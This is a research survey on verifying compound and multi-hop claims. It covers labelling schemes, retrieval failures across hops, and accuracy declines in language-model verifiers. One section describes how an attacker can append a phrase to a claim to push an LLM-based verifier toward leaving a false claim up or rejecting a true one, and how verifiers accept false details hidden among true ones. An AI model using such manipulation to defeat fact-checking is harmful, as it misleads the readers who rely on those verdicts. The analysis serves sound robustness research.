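Other schemes give mixed claims a separate label. WiCE labels sentences "supported", "partially supported" or "not supported". A sentence is partially supported unless all of its parts are supported or all are unsupported, and 54.7% of the sentences in the development set got this label. Kamoi and colleagues argue that a typical entailment dataset would label both partly supported and wholly unsupported sentences "neutral", which doesn't help someone trying to verify a fact. But WiCE has no separate label for contradiction. "Holt wrote *Tin Harbour* and was born in 1961" gets the same label as "Holt wrote *Tin Harbour* and dislikes sailing", although the evidence contradicts only one of them.

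AVeriTeC keeps the three usual labels and adds "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The new label covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only run unopposed. It isn't mainly for claims whose parts have different verdicts. The guidelines tell annotators to split a compound claim into separate claims where they can. If the parts are too closely connected to split, the claim is refuted when one part is refuted and the other can't be checked, and "not enough information" when one part is supported and the other can't be checked, as in Kleene's table. For a claim that one thing caused another, annotators judge the causal link and not the two facts.

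The guidelines don't list the case where one part of a claim is supported and another is refuted. "Refuted" is the natural reading, because the guidelines reserve the conflicting label for claims that the evidence doesn't explicitly refute. But *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), which reports on a later competition, gave human evaluators a looser definition, telling them to choose the conflicting label if a claim "has both supporting and refuting evidence". Taken literally, that describes any claim with one true part and one false part.

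The table shows how each scheme would label a two-part claim, assuming that annotators don't split it.

| The two parts | Kleene's rule | HoVer | WiCE | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supported and refuted | refuted | not supported | partially supported | refuted, or conflicting under the evaluators' definition |
| supported and uncheckable | not enough information | not supported | partially supported | not enough information |
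| refuted and uncheckable | refuted | not supported | not supported | refuted |

Journalists often use a scale instead. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, has six ratings, including "half true". *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) tested whether a simple calculation could reproduce such ratings from yes-or-no answers to questions about a claim. On average, the result was one step away from the published rating. For one claim, two answers were "yes" and two were "no", so the calculation gave "half true", but the published rating was "barely true". The paper explains that some questions matter more than others. Kleene's rule avoids this problem because one false part refutes the whole claim, however minor that part is. It therefore can't distinguish a small slip from a false central charge.

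### How one added phrase can change the label

An attacker can exploit a scheme that leaves the label unclear. Suppose a website removes only refuted claims, and an attacker posts that Inger Holt was born in 1961, which is refuted. If the attacker adds "and dislikes sailing", the claim is still refuted under Kleene's rule but may not be under other definitions, in which case the website would leave it up.

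*ElementCheck* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model compare a claim with Google results. The prompt defines a claim as refuted if the results contradict part of it and none of them supports that part. It instructs the model to answer "not enough evidence" if any part can't be verified. The longer claim about Holt meets both definitions, and the prompt doesn't give either priority. If the model chooses "not enough evidence", the false birth year stays online. Adding a sentence to the prompt that gives "refuted" priority would remove the ambiguity.

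Schemes that give partial credit have a different weakness, because an attacker can improve a false claim's label by adding something true. Under WiCE's labels, "Holt was born in 1961" is not supported, but "Holt was born in 1961 and wrote *Tin Harbour*" is partially supported. A scale that counts "yes" answers would also rate the longer claim higher.

When a verifier has only two labels, an attacker's obvious target is a true claim. Adding an uncheckable phrase to an accurate report changes the verdict to "not supported", or to "refuted" in a system like CoVer, and the attacker can then present that verdict as proof that the report was wrong. Under Kleene's rule, the same addition changes "supported" to "not enough information", so the attacker can still remove a favourable verdict but can't replace it with an unfavourable one.

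### When to abstain

"Not enough information" is the right label when the evidence refutes no part of a conjunction and leaves at least one part open. Hidey and colleagues test this by adding an unverifiable phrase to claims. In the claim about Duff McKagan, the added phrase, which says he was born in Seattle, is true. A verifier that relied on a web search or on its training could reasonably answer "supported", but the contest, which accepted only Wikipedia as evidence, would mark that answer wrong.

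Abstaining is a mistake, however, when the evidence settles the claim but the verifier can't interpret it reliably. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026) tested a system that answered "not enough evidence" whenever an entailment model and a language model gave different verdicts. They used 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, which they hadn't chosen for being compound. Across three language models, the rule corrected 11 to 77 of each model's wrong verdicts but overturned 133 to 178 correct ones. When the verdicts differed, the language model's was right more than three-quarters of the time, so most disagreements came from the entailment model's errors and not from a gap in the evidence.

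For a single part of a compound claim, abstaining wrongly does less damage than wrongly answering "supported". If a verifier abstains on the one false part of a conjunction and judges the others correctly, Kleene's rule gives "not enough information", whereas if it accepts the false part, the whole claim is labelled "supported". Akhter and colleagues likewise found that abstaining on parts spread fewer errors to the final verdict than confident mistakes did, but their more cautious model also recognised fewer of the false parts. It abstained on 35% of all parts and recognised only 3.9% of the false ones, while a less cautious model abstained on 15.8% and recognised 31.4%. Their test of whole claims allowed only "true" and "false", so a verifier got no credit for correctly leaving a claim open.

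## Why does the evidence search fail as a claim needs more documents?

A verifier can apply these labels correctly only if its search finds the evidence, and searches miss more of the evidence as claims need more documents. HoVer gives the clearest measurements of this decline because it starts with claims that need two Wikipedia articles and extends them to need one more article at a time.

### How HoVer hides the pages a search needs

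The two-hop claims come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two Wikipedia articles to answer. Crowd-workers rewrote each question and its answer as a statement, without adding or dropping information. One resulting claim is that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier competes in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series in a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for the 2006 model year. The article on the car gives the model year, and the article on Carpentier gives the car and the series.

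To make a three-hop claim, Jiang and colleagues found another article that linked to something named in the claim, and a worker replaced the name with a description from that article. The article on the 1997 season of CART, another American racing championship, lists Carpentier as the best newcomer. In the longer claim, "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season" therefore drives the Ford Fusion. A verifier now needs the season's article to identify the rookie and still needs Carpentier's article to check what he drives.

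"Carpentier" was the rare word that best distinguished his article from millions of others. Without that name, the claim still shares "Ford Fusion" and "NASCAR Sprint Cup Series" with his article, but it also shares them with the articles on other drivers who raced the same car. The substitution adds a third article to find and makes one of the original two harder to find.

The team also excluded any new article whose title already appeared in the text of the existing ones. A verifier that has found the car's article therefore has no mention of the 1997 season to follow, so it has to find the season through the description in the claim and work from there to Carpentier.

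A second substitution produces a four-hop claim. Jiang and colleagues give three versions of this example, which hide different pages.

| Claim | Needed pages that it names | Needed pages that it doesn't name |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | Ford Fusion, Patrick Carpentier | none |
| Three hops | Ford Fusion, 1997 CART season | Patrick Carpentier |
| Four hops, car described as "the model of car Trevor Bayne drives" | Trevor Bayne, 1997 CART season | Ford Fusion, Patrick Carpentier |
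| Four hops, season described by its last race | Ford Fusion, 1997 Marlboro 500 | 1997 CART season, Patrick Carpentier |
| Four hops, NASCAR described by a racetrack it used | Ford Fusion, 1997 CART season, Saugus Speedway | Patrick Carpentier |

The versions aren't equally hard. The one that describes the season still contains "1997", "Cart" and "season", so a word search may well find the season's page. The last version names every page except Carpentier's, but it also drops "NASCAR", one of the few remaining words that connected the claim to his article.

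Claims average 19.0 tokens at two hops, 24.2 at three and 31.6 at four, so longer claims give the search more words to work with. But the added words describe the new article, so they pull the search toward that article rather than toward the page the claim no longer names.

### A steeper fall than independent misses would produce

Jiang and colleagues ran one word-matching search for each supported claim in HoVer's development set and counted how often the results included every document the claim needed. *Appendices for Baleen* puts the collection searched at about five million passages, each the first paragraph of a Wikipedia page.

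| Documents returned | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 53.4% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| 25 | 66.2% | 24.9% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% |

If a search found each document independently and with the same probability, an 80% success rate at two hops would imply a rate of about 89% per document (0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.80). At that rate, the search would find all the documents for 72% of three-hop claims and 64% of four-hop claims, but the actual figures are 39% and 16%.

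The gap is even wider with five results. The search found both documents for 42% of two-hop claims, which works out to about 65% per document. At that rate, it would find every document for 27% of three-hop claims and 18% of four-hop claims. It actually did so for 10% and 0.4%, the latter being about two claims out of some 500.

The difference between named and unnamed pages could account for most of this. A rough model of the top 100 results assumes that the search finds any named page 89% of the time. A three-hop claim like the one about Carpentier has two named pages and one unnamed page, so an overall success rate of 39% would mean that the search finds the unnamed page only about half the time. At the same rates, the search would find every page for 19% of four-hop claims with two named and two unnamed pages, close to the observed 16%. The model is crude because some two-hop claims already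 leave a page unnamed and some four-hop claims leave only one unnamed.

The figures also cover only true claims. A wrong name or detail in a false claim could lead the search to an irrelevant page, so results for false claims may be worse.

FEVER shows a similar drop, even though nobody wrote its claims to hide page names. The earlier model that Hidey and colleagues describe fell from 86% on claims that needed one sentence of evidence to 3% on claims that needed three or more. If it had missed each sentence independently, it would have scored about 64% on claims that needed three. These figures count sentences instead of documents, so they also include errors from the second step, which selects sentences within the documents.

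### Too few places in the results

A four-hop claim needs four documents, so a search that returns five results can include only one wrong document. Returning more results leaves room for more wrong documents, but it gives the next step more to read. Jiang and colleagues passed the top 20 documents to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which scored each one against the claim. After this step, the system selected exactly the right documents for 34.0% of two-hop claims, 5.8% of three-hop claims and 1.0% of four-hop claims.

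The search also failed at the step after the word search, when BERT chose among the candidate documents. Even when the researchers made sure that the candidates included every needed document, BERT picked exactly the right set for only 26.2% of four-hop claims. People scored 65.8% on a sample of 100 claims with all numbers of hops. On the complete task, which required evidence from every needed document and the right verdict, the best system scored 14.9% and people scored 81%.

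Newer search models have the same difficulty. Many verifiers now use embedding search, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. In principle, this could match a description to a page that uses different words. *RARE* (2026) tests such models on collections with many near-duplicate passages. For financial questions that needed one passage, an OpenAI embedding model ranked it in the top ten 90.1% of the time. Across all 645 financial questions, which needed one to four passages, the top ten included every needed passage for only 42.9%. Excluding the one-passage questions lowers this to about 28%. If the model had missed each passage independently at the one-passage rate, the figure would have been about 74%. By the same calculation, BM25, a standard word-matching method, reaches about 22%, so embedding search was only slightly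 better.

One reason is that a single vector has to represent the whole question. *Breaking the Static Graph* (Lau, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this often fails when only a bridge entity connects the question to the evidence. A bridge entity is a person or thing that links two documents, as Carpentier links the 1997 season to the Ford Fusion. The model can't identify him from the claim's meaning unless it learned in training who won the award.

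Average scores can hide these failures because they count partial evidence. In *TreeHop* (2025), a single search found between 45.4% and 68.3% of the needed passages, depending on the dataset, but found the complete set for only 12.7% to 43.5% of questions. A verifier that found two of the three pages for the Carpentier claim would score fairly well on the first measure, even if only the missing page recorded what he drove.

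### Using one result to write the next query

The obvious remedy is to search in rounds. Once the first round finds Carpentier's name in the article on the 1997 season, the next query can include it. GoldEn, an early system of this kind discussed in *Baleen* (2021), formed its next query from words in the documents it had already found.

But a mistake in one round can spoil the next. In the version that describes the season by its last race, the verifier has to identify the season before it can identify the driver. If it wrongly picks the 1996 season, it will read that Alex Zanardi was rookie of the year and search for Zanardi's NASCAR career. More searches about Zanardi won't help, and the verifier may reject a true claim because he doesn't fit it. Even if each of four rounds had a 90% chance of going right, all four would succeed only 66% of the time.

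Multi-hop dense retrieval (MDR) does the same thing without writing a query in words. *GRITHopper* (Erker, Reimers and Gurevych, 2025) describes a system that stores a vector for every passage in advance. In the first round, it turns the claim into a vector and fetches the closest passage. It then joins that passage to the claim, turns the combined text into a new vector and searches again. The passage about the 1997 season adds Carpentier's name to the query, so the new vector should lie closer to his article. Each round needs only one call to the model.

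MDR works less well beyond two hops, according to Erker and colleagues. The query grows with every passage, and most of the added text is irrelevant. The article on the 1997 season adds 17 races and many drivers along with the one name that matters. In *Reasoning Paths as Signals*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize systems that simply join the claim to earlier evidence, because later searches can drift from the claim or return redundant results. Their own system represents the words of the claim and evidence as a network and uses the connections to form the next query.

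A search in rounds also has to stop at the right time. Zheng and colleagues found that their verdicts on HoVer were most accurate when the number of rounds matched the number of hops. Fewer rounds left out evidence, and more rounds added distracting text. But the number of hops isn't given with a claim. Erker and colleagues measured the difficulty of deciding when to stop on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four passages, using a small pool of candidates. Their system's first choice was correct 82.3% of the time on average when it didn't have to decide when to stop, and 75.0% when it did. Another system, Beam Retriever, fell from about 81% to 38.2%.

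### Keeping only the useful sentences

The Baleen system deals with the growing query by shortening the evidence after every round, a method called condensed retrieval. It searches with the claim and fetches 25 passages. A second model reads them and keeps only the sentences that seem relevant, which in the example would include the one naming Carpentier as rookie of the year. The system adds those sentences to the claim and searches again, running four rounds in all and fetching a total of 100 passages.

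Two other features help Baleen with long claims. First, it compares a passage with separate parts of the query instead of encoding the whole query as one vector, so Carpentier's article can score well for matching his name and his championship even though it doesn't mention the car's model year. Second, because HoVer lists the documents each claim needs but not the order in which to look for them, Baleen uses its own search model during training to work out which documents it can find first and which depend on earlier results.

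The figures below show the share of claims for which all the needed passages were among the top 100. ColBERT-Hop is a comparison system in the same paper, built on an earlier search model.

| System | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word search (Jiang and colleagues) | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| ColBERT-Hop (*Baleen*) | 95.8% | 77.9% | 47.6% |
| Baleen (*Baleen*) | 97.7% | 93.1% | 85.1% |

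On four-hop claims, Baleen reduces the share with missing evidence from 84% to 15%. It runs four searches instead of one but returns no more passages. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching in rounds, because Baleen also has a much better method of matching passages to queries. Its success rate still falls faster as hops increase than it would if it missed documents independently of one another. The two-hop rate implies a four-hop rate of about 95%, but the actual rate is 85%.

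### Letting a language model direct the search

A language model can read passages and write queries without a specially trained search model. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) describes a program for HoVer in which the model alternates between writing search queries and summarising the facts in the results, much as Baleen condenses its passages. The program writes up to three queries in each of four rounds and returns up to 100 passages.

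One of the paper's examples is a claim about a director "known for his work on Miss Potter" who received an award nomination for *Babe*. Checking the claim requires three articles: those on *Miss Potter*, its director Chris Noonan, and the Academy Award for Best Director. The claim doesn't name Noonan, so the program should get his name from the *Miss Potter* article and use it in a later query.

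A language model may also be able to supply the name without searching for it. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) includes an instruction for HoVer searches that an automatic procedure improved over many trials. The original called for one follow-up query. The improved version adds that when a claim mentions "the drummer" or "the director" without a name, the model should "infer and include the likely person page(s)". This can skip a step in the chain, and it works best for people who appear often in the model's training data. A wrong guess sends the search to the wrong page, just as a wrong result in an earlier round would.

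Another set of instructions, in *From Answers to Policies* (2026), has the model keep a list of the articles it has found and those it still needs, and not treat part of a claim as settled just because its words appear in a search result. This is sensible for claims like the Carpentier claim, where an article on another driver can contain all the right words about the car and the championship.

More recent tests let language-model agents choose how to search. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models questions about scientific papers. Each model started from one paper and could search by keyword, follow citations and read sections until it answered or reached its limit. Every model was worse at finding two needed papers than one. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, read the needed paper in 87.3% of one-paper questions and both needed papers in 77.7% of two-paper questions.

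This drop is no larger than we would expect if the agent missed each paper independently, since 87.3% squared is about 76%. Google's Gemini-3 Pro shows a similar drop, from 86.8% to 75.2%. One explanation is that the second paper was no harder to find than the first, because an agent could reach either through the starting paper's citations. In HoVer, by contrast, each added document usually removes a name that the search relied on. However, the agents were answering questions, not checking claims, and the test required only one or two papers, so it can't show what happens when four are needed.

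### Linking the documents in advance

Some systems try to avoid repeated searches by connecting people, places and other things in a graph beforehand. A search can then start from a name in the question and follow the connections. Lau and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a question about which university Marie Curie's doctoral advisor attended. The right path leads from Curie to her advisor, Gabriel Lippmann, and then to the École Normale Supérieure. But Curie has a much stronger connection to radioactivity, and following it leads the search away from Lippmann. They have a language model judge which connections suit the question and adjust the weights of those connections before the search begins, so that a single pass can follow the right path.

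*ClaimPKG* (Pham, Nguyen and Bui, 2025) deals with unnamed people more directly. It rewrites a claim as a set of relations and puts a placeholder such as "unknown_0" wherever the claim describes something without naming it. For the three-hop example, it might record that unknown_0 was the rookie of the 1997 season and drives a Ford Fusion. It then searches a database for candidates and ranks them higher if they are connected to more of the things the claim names. Carpentier would be connected to both the season and the car, while other Ford Fusion drivers would be connected only to the car. The method depends on the database containing those connections, and a false detail in the claim could lead it to rank the wrong person higher.

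### How much of the gap remains, and the cost of closing it

The most recent HoVer search scores broken down by hop appear to be from Zheng and colleagues, but they use a different measure, sentence-level F1. This combines the share of needed sentences that a system found with the share of its chosen sentences that were needed. The human scores in the table come from the 100 claims on which Jiang and colleagues tested people.

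| Sentence F1 | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system (Jiang and colleagues) | 57.2 | 49.8 | 45.0 |
| Baleen, as reported by Zheng and colleagues | 81.2 | 82.5 | 80.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 82.3 | 83.1 | 81.1 |
| People (Jiang and colleagues) | 86.5 | 93.1 | 87.3 |

By this measure, the newest system has closed about 85% of the gap between the original system and people at four hops, and about 77% at three. Nearly all of that progress had come by 2021, since the newest system scores only about one point higher than Baleen at each length. F1 gives partial credit, so it doesn't measure how often a system found all the evidence. The original system had an F1 of 45.0 at four hops but chose exactly the right sentences for only 0.2% of claims.

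Results from 2026 are harder to compare. Lau and colleagues test on HoVer, but they combine three- and four-hop claims and search a collection of 9,440 passages instead of five million. *HyperProve* (2026) reports finding 96.2% of the needed passages within ten results for HotpotQA, the source of HoVer's two-hop claims, and 82.3% for MuSiQue, where some questions need four passages. These too are shares of individual passages, so the search must find complete sets less often.

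Extra searches take time and money, and how much depends heavily on how the system produces each new query. TreeHop updates the query's vector directly, without generating any text, and takes 0.1 seconds per question in the second round and 0.2 in the third. Language models are slower. In *AI-Voyager* (2026), removing repeated searches from a system for questions about AI governance cut the average number of model calls from 8.6 to 4.2 and the 95th-percentile response time from 15.1 seconds to 4.6, but the share of evidence found also fell, from 83.0% to 73.7%. The agents in AgentHop were more expensive still, with Claude Opus 4.6 averaging about 11 rounds and 110,000 tokens per question.

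A developer who cares mainly about verdicts may see little reason to search in rounds. When Zheng and colleagues replaced their search in rounds with a single search, verdict accuracy on four-hop claims fell only from 78.4% to 77.4%, because a verifier can often reach the right verdict without all the evidence. Some recent verifiers still begin with a keyword search that takes little compute. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) uses one called BM25 to fetch ten documents for each HoVer claim, and applies the same search to the other language-model systems it tests. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, the top ten results contained all the needed documents for only 3% of four-hop claims, though their search ranked pages somewhat differently from BM25.

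## Do longer claims stay hard when all the evidence is supplied?

Researchers test whether long claims are also harder to judge by giving the verifier the gold evidence and scoring only its verdict. When Jiang and colleagues did this with HoVer, a verifier trained on the dataset did about as well on four-hop claims as on two-hop claims. But language models with little or no training on HoVer do worse as claims need more documents, even when given every document.

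### A trained verifier that barely declined

Jiang and colleagues trained BERT on about 18,000 HoVer claims to choose between "supported" and "not supported", then tested it on the 4,000 claims in the development set. The table gives accuracy by number of hops.

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with gold evidence | 79.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| BERT with the claim alone | 57.5% | 67.7% | 63.6% |
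| People with gold evidence | 92.6% | 88.4% | 87.2% |

BERT's scores at two and four hops differ by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. People's scores fell by 5.4 points, but they judged only 100 claims in all, so changing one or two answers could account for the drop.

When the same trained model was given the sentences the system had retrieved instead of the gold evidence, its overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 67.6%. BERT scored 63.7% with no evidence. The full system's sharp drop in accuracy on long claims therefore came mainly from the search.

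The flat scores don't prove that BERT combined four documents as well as it combined two, because longer claims seem to contain more clues to their own labels. Without evidence, BERT scored about 4 points higher at two hops, and 13 higher at four, than a program that always gives the more common label. Gold evidence added 22 points at two hops but only 15 at four.

The mix of labels may also have narrowed the differences in scores between shorter and longer claims. In the training set, 72% of two-hop claims are supported, compared with 54% at three hops and 41% at four. In the development set, the shares are 46%, 53% and 49%. A model that had learned to associate short claims with the "supported" label would make extra mistakes when tested on two-hop claims, which would hide some of the advantage of having fewer documents to combine. BERT did best at three hops, where the shares in the two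 sets are nearly the same.

*EX-FEVER* (2023), a dataset of about 61,000 two- and three-hop claims by Ma, Xu and colleagues, gives a further reason for doubt. Its annotators wrote an explanation for each claim that summarises the documents needed to check it and, if the claim is refuted, points out the wrong detail. Ma and colleagues trained a verifier on HoVer and gave it these explanations as evidence. It was right on 33.8% of claims, about what it would have scored by always answering "supported". The explanations read differently from HoVer's Wikipedia sentences, which may account for some of the failure, but a verifier that had learned to compare claims with evidence in general should still have done better.

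### Prompted models lose between 4 and 17 points

Three studies report how other models do on the same 4,000 HoVer claims with gold evidence. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, allowed each model only 20 examples from HoVer. They tested OpenAI's Codex, which was trained on program code; Google's FLAN-T5; and DeBERTaV3, an entailment model already trained on FEVER and similar datasets. Gong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Noisy Crowd*, tested two open language models, Vicuna-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, without examples. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectFact*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3 and their own system, which runs on GPT-4o-mini.

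All three studies use macro-F1, which scores a verifier separately on each label and averages the two scores. Random guessing scores about 50 on HoVer's development set, which has 1,126 two-hop, 1,835 three-hop and 1,039 four-hop claims.

| Verifier | Study | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Change from two to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | Pan and colleagues | 77.2 | 66.0 | 60.5 | −16.7 |
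| FLAN-T5 | Pan and colleagues | 73.7 | 65.7 | 58.1 | −15.6 |
| Codex | Pan and colleagues | 70.6 | 66.5 | 63.5 | −7.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | Gong and colleagues | 64.1 | 64.6 | 59.6 | −4.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Gong and colleagues | 67.9 | 64.0 | 62.1 | −5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Zhao and colleagues | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3 | Zhao and colleagues | 76.1 | 74.5 | 59.7 | −16.4 |
| ReflectFact | Zhao and colleagues | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 | −9.6 |

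Every verifier in the table did worse at four hops than at two. The decline is real, since with over 1,000 claims at each length, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. Some of the losses also look larger when scores are compared with random guessing. FLAN-T5, for example, beat random guessing by 24 points at two hops but by only 8 at four.

Training explains much of the contrast with Jiang and colleagues' result. Pan and colleagues' BERT verifier, trained on 20 examples, scored 53.4, 50.9 and 50.9, close to guessing at every claim length. A similar model trained on thousands of examples reached about 80% accuracy. Prompting also affects accuracy. On 1,000 EX-FEVER claims with three possible labels, Ma and colleagues found that supplying the gold documents raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy only from 45.8% to 47.9%. Three worked examples brought it to 58.7%.

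### Newer models score higher but still decline

GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, beats the older Codex by five to seven points at every length, but its score falls about as much as Codex's between two and four hops. Qwen3, from 2025, keeps up with GPT-4o-mini up to three hops and then drops by almost 15 points.

ReflectFact has GPT-4o-mini identify anything that a claim describes without naming, split the claim into questions, answer them from the evidence and combine the answers into a verdict. The model also rechecks its work along the way. The system has the best score at each length, but it still loses 9.6 points between two and four hops. Zhao and colleagues argue that its advantage grows with the number of hops. Its lead over plain GPT-4o-mini does grow on EX-FEVER, from 6.6 points to 8.4, but on HoVer it is 6.6 points at two hops, 3.8 at three and 4.9 at four.

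The EX-FEVER results also make it unlikely that HoVer's uneven labels cause the decline. EX-FEVER has nearly equal numbers of supported and refuted claims at both two and three hops. Zhao and colleagues used 4,071 of its claims, leaving out those labelled "not enough information". GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 80.1 at two hops to 72.1 at three, and ReflectFact's from 86.7 to 80.6.

None of these tests includes a leading model from 2026. The closest evidence is from *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), which gave two small recent models questions to answer instead of claims to check. Each question came with ten passages, including all those needed to answer it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 90% of the questions correctly on HotpotQA, which needs two passages, and 71% on MuSiQue, which needs two to four. GPT-5.4 mini scored 93% and 82%. With 100 questions from each dataset, GPT-5.4 mini's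 gap is barely larger than chance could produce, and the datasets differ in more than the number of passages. The results do suggest that newer models still have some trouble with long chains of facts.

### Possible causes

Longer claims may stay hard partly because a verifier has to resolve the references in them. Most three- and four-hop claims in HoVer run over several sentences, so the verifier has to know what "it" or "the driver" refers to. Pan and colleagues cite a claim that Emery is a ghost town and that "It is near the city that lies close to the Ohio Turnpike." Their system has a language model write a plan for checking each claim. In this case, the plan checked whether some other city near Emery was close to the city by the turnpike, instead of checking Emery itself. The researchers examined 100 wrong verdicts at each claim length and found badly structured plans in 19% of those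 for two-hop claims and 57% of those for four-hop claims.

Gong and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which Vicuna checked the parts of a claim one at a time, with or without the full claim in view. A part such as "The coach was an employee of the Cleveland Browns" doesn't identify the coach, so the full claim should help. Including it raised the score by 0.2 points for two-hop claims, 3.9 for three-hop claims and 7.7 for four-hop claims. But the parts lacked context because the claim had been split, so the test is weaker evidence about a model that reads the claim whole.

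Replacing a description with a name can also remove information. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a model replaced "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" with *War Dogs*, which came out in 2016. The new wording was easier to check but no longer contained the false year.

Longer claims also make a verifier track more intermediate results, and a mistake in one can make the rest wrong. When Zhao and colleagues removed the step in which ReflectFact rechecks its reasoning, the score fell by 2.7 points at two hops, 3.1 at three and 3.8 at four. The drop grew with the number of hops, as expected, but the differences between lengths are too small to rely on. Kwon and colleagues saw a larger effect when they added a second model to check each step as the first one wrote it. Averaged over five open models, accuracy rose by 4.8 points on HotpotQA and 11.7 on MuSiQue.

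When a claim needs four documents, the model also has more text to read. Gong and colleagues had Mixtral summarise the relevant facts in each passage and gave Vicuna the summaries along with the original passages. Vicuna's score at four hops rose from 59.6 to 63.9, while its scores at two and three hops hardly changed, so the decline disappeared. The summaries made the prompt longer, which suggests that length alone wasn't the problem. Mixtral summarised each passage separately, so it couldn't have combined the documents for Vicuna. Vicuna's main difficulty was probably picking out the relevant facts. This could also help explain why BERT did so well at four hops, since Jiang and colleagues designed their verdict model to read selected sentences, whereas Pan and colleagues count whole documents as gold evidence.

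A longer claim also has more details that could be false. Gong and colleagues argue that language models tend to compare the overall meaning of claim and evidence and overlook small errors. If so, the extra mistakes at four hops should mostly come from accepting false claims. Macro-F1 can't show whether they do, because it combines those mistakes with rejections of true claims.

### Longer claims or more hops?

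All these results compare claims that differ in length as well as in hops. HoVer's claims grow from an average of 19 tokens at two hops to about 32 at four. In EX-FEVER, the averages are 21.6 words at two hops and 30.7 at three. A verifier that did worse on longer sentences, regardless of hops, would show the same decline.

Comparing the two datasets doesn't show whether extra hops or extra length makes claims harder. GPT-4o-mini lost 7.8 points on HoVer over two extra hops and about 13 extra tokens, and 8.0 points on EX-FEVER over one extra hop and 9 extra words. Its loss per hop was twice as large on EX-FEVER, while its loss per word was more similar across the datasets, which suggests that length mattered more. Qwen3's results suggest the opposite, since it lost 8.2 points per hop on HoVer and 6.6 on EX-FEVER, but nearly twice as much per word on HoVer.

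The false claims also differ by hop count. HoVer's annotators made some of them by negating a true claim, but the dataset includes negated claims only at two hops. If negations are unusually easy or hard to judge, they affect only the two-hop score.

A clean test would hold everything fixed except the number of documents that the verifier has to connect. Two claims about the imaginary novelist show how:

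- "Inger Holt, who was born in 1951 and wrote *Tin Harbour*, comes from Bergen."
- "The author of *Tin Harbour*, a novel that appeared in 1979, comes from Bergen."

Both claims have 14 words, and changing "Bergen" to "Lisbon" makes either one false. Checking the claim that names Holt requires only her page, while checking the one that leaves her unnamed also requires the page on the novel. If the verifier received both pages each time, and half the claims of each kind were false, a difference in accuracy would come from having to connect the pages. A second test could lengthen a claim without adding documents.

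The gold evidence would also have to be complete. Kwon and colleagues used a language model to check whether the passages supplied with each question led to its answer, and found no complete path for 3.1% of HotpotQA's validation questions and 14.2% of MuSiQue's. They removed those questions before testing. Otherwise, MuSiQue, which has longer chains, would have looked harder partly because its evidence had more gaps.

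Removing one document and checking whether the verdict changes would also help, because a verifier can be right on a four-hop claim without using the evidence for all four hops. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes such a test on 7,978 HoVer examples, some of which lack the evidence for one hop. One verifier had learned the label "not enough information" from examples with placeholder text in place of evidence. It never gave that label when a single hop was missing, and its rate of false "supported" verdicts was 43.1%. After training on examples with a missing hop, the rate was 9.7%. No human checked that the remaining evidence was insufficient to settle each claim, so some of the "supported" verdicts counted as false may have been right.

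## Why can one false part pass among true ones?

An attacker who hides a false statement among true ones needs the verifier to accept a false claim. Macro-F1 combines this error with the rejection of true claims. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) measured the two errors separately for eight commercial language models. All eight accepted more false claims when the most prominent part of the claim was true, with increases ranging from 2 to almost 27 percentage points.

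### Two procedures that agree on ordinary tests

The study contrasts two ways of checking a claim. The first is the every-part standard:

accept if and only if, for every part cᵢ of the claim, some set of evidence Sᵢ supports cᵢ

Liu and colleagues call this the "closed-world assumption", because it treats missing support as a reason to reject. It gives the same verdicts as Kleene's rule would if "refuted" and "not enough information" were one label. Systems that check parts separately often use it to combine the results. For example, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) counts a sentence as supported only if all its parts are.

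The second procedure is a shortcut called salient-constraint checking ("constraint" is the study's word for a part):

accept if and only if some single piece of evidence e supports c*, the most prominent part

A part is more prominent when the evidence bears on it more directly, without having to be combined with other evidence. In practice, c* is usually the sentence's main statement, which one line of text or one table cell can confirm.

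Suppose a dataset contains the true claim "Inger Holt, born in 1951, wrote *Tin Harbour*." The main statement is that she wrote the novel. To make a false version, an annotator would typically change the most noticeable detail, in this case the title. The two procedures then give the same verdict on both versions:

- For the true claim, the evidence supports every part, including the most prominent one, so both procedures accept.
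- For the false claim, the evidence contradicts the most prominent part, so both procedures reject.

A verifier's score on such a dataset cannot show which procedure it follows. Changing the birth year to 1961 instead would distinguish the two procedures, because a verifier using the shortcut would confirm that Holt wrote the novel and accept the claim, while one that requires every part to be true would reject it.

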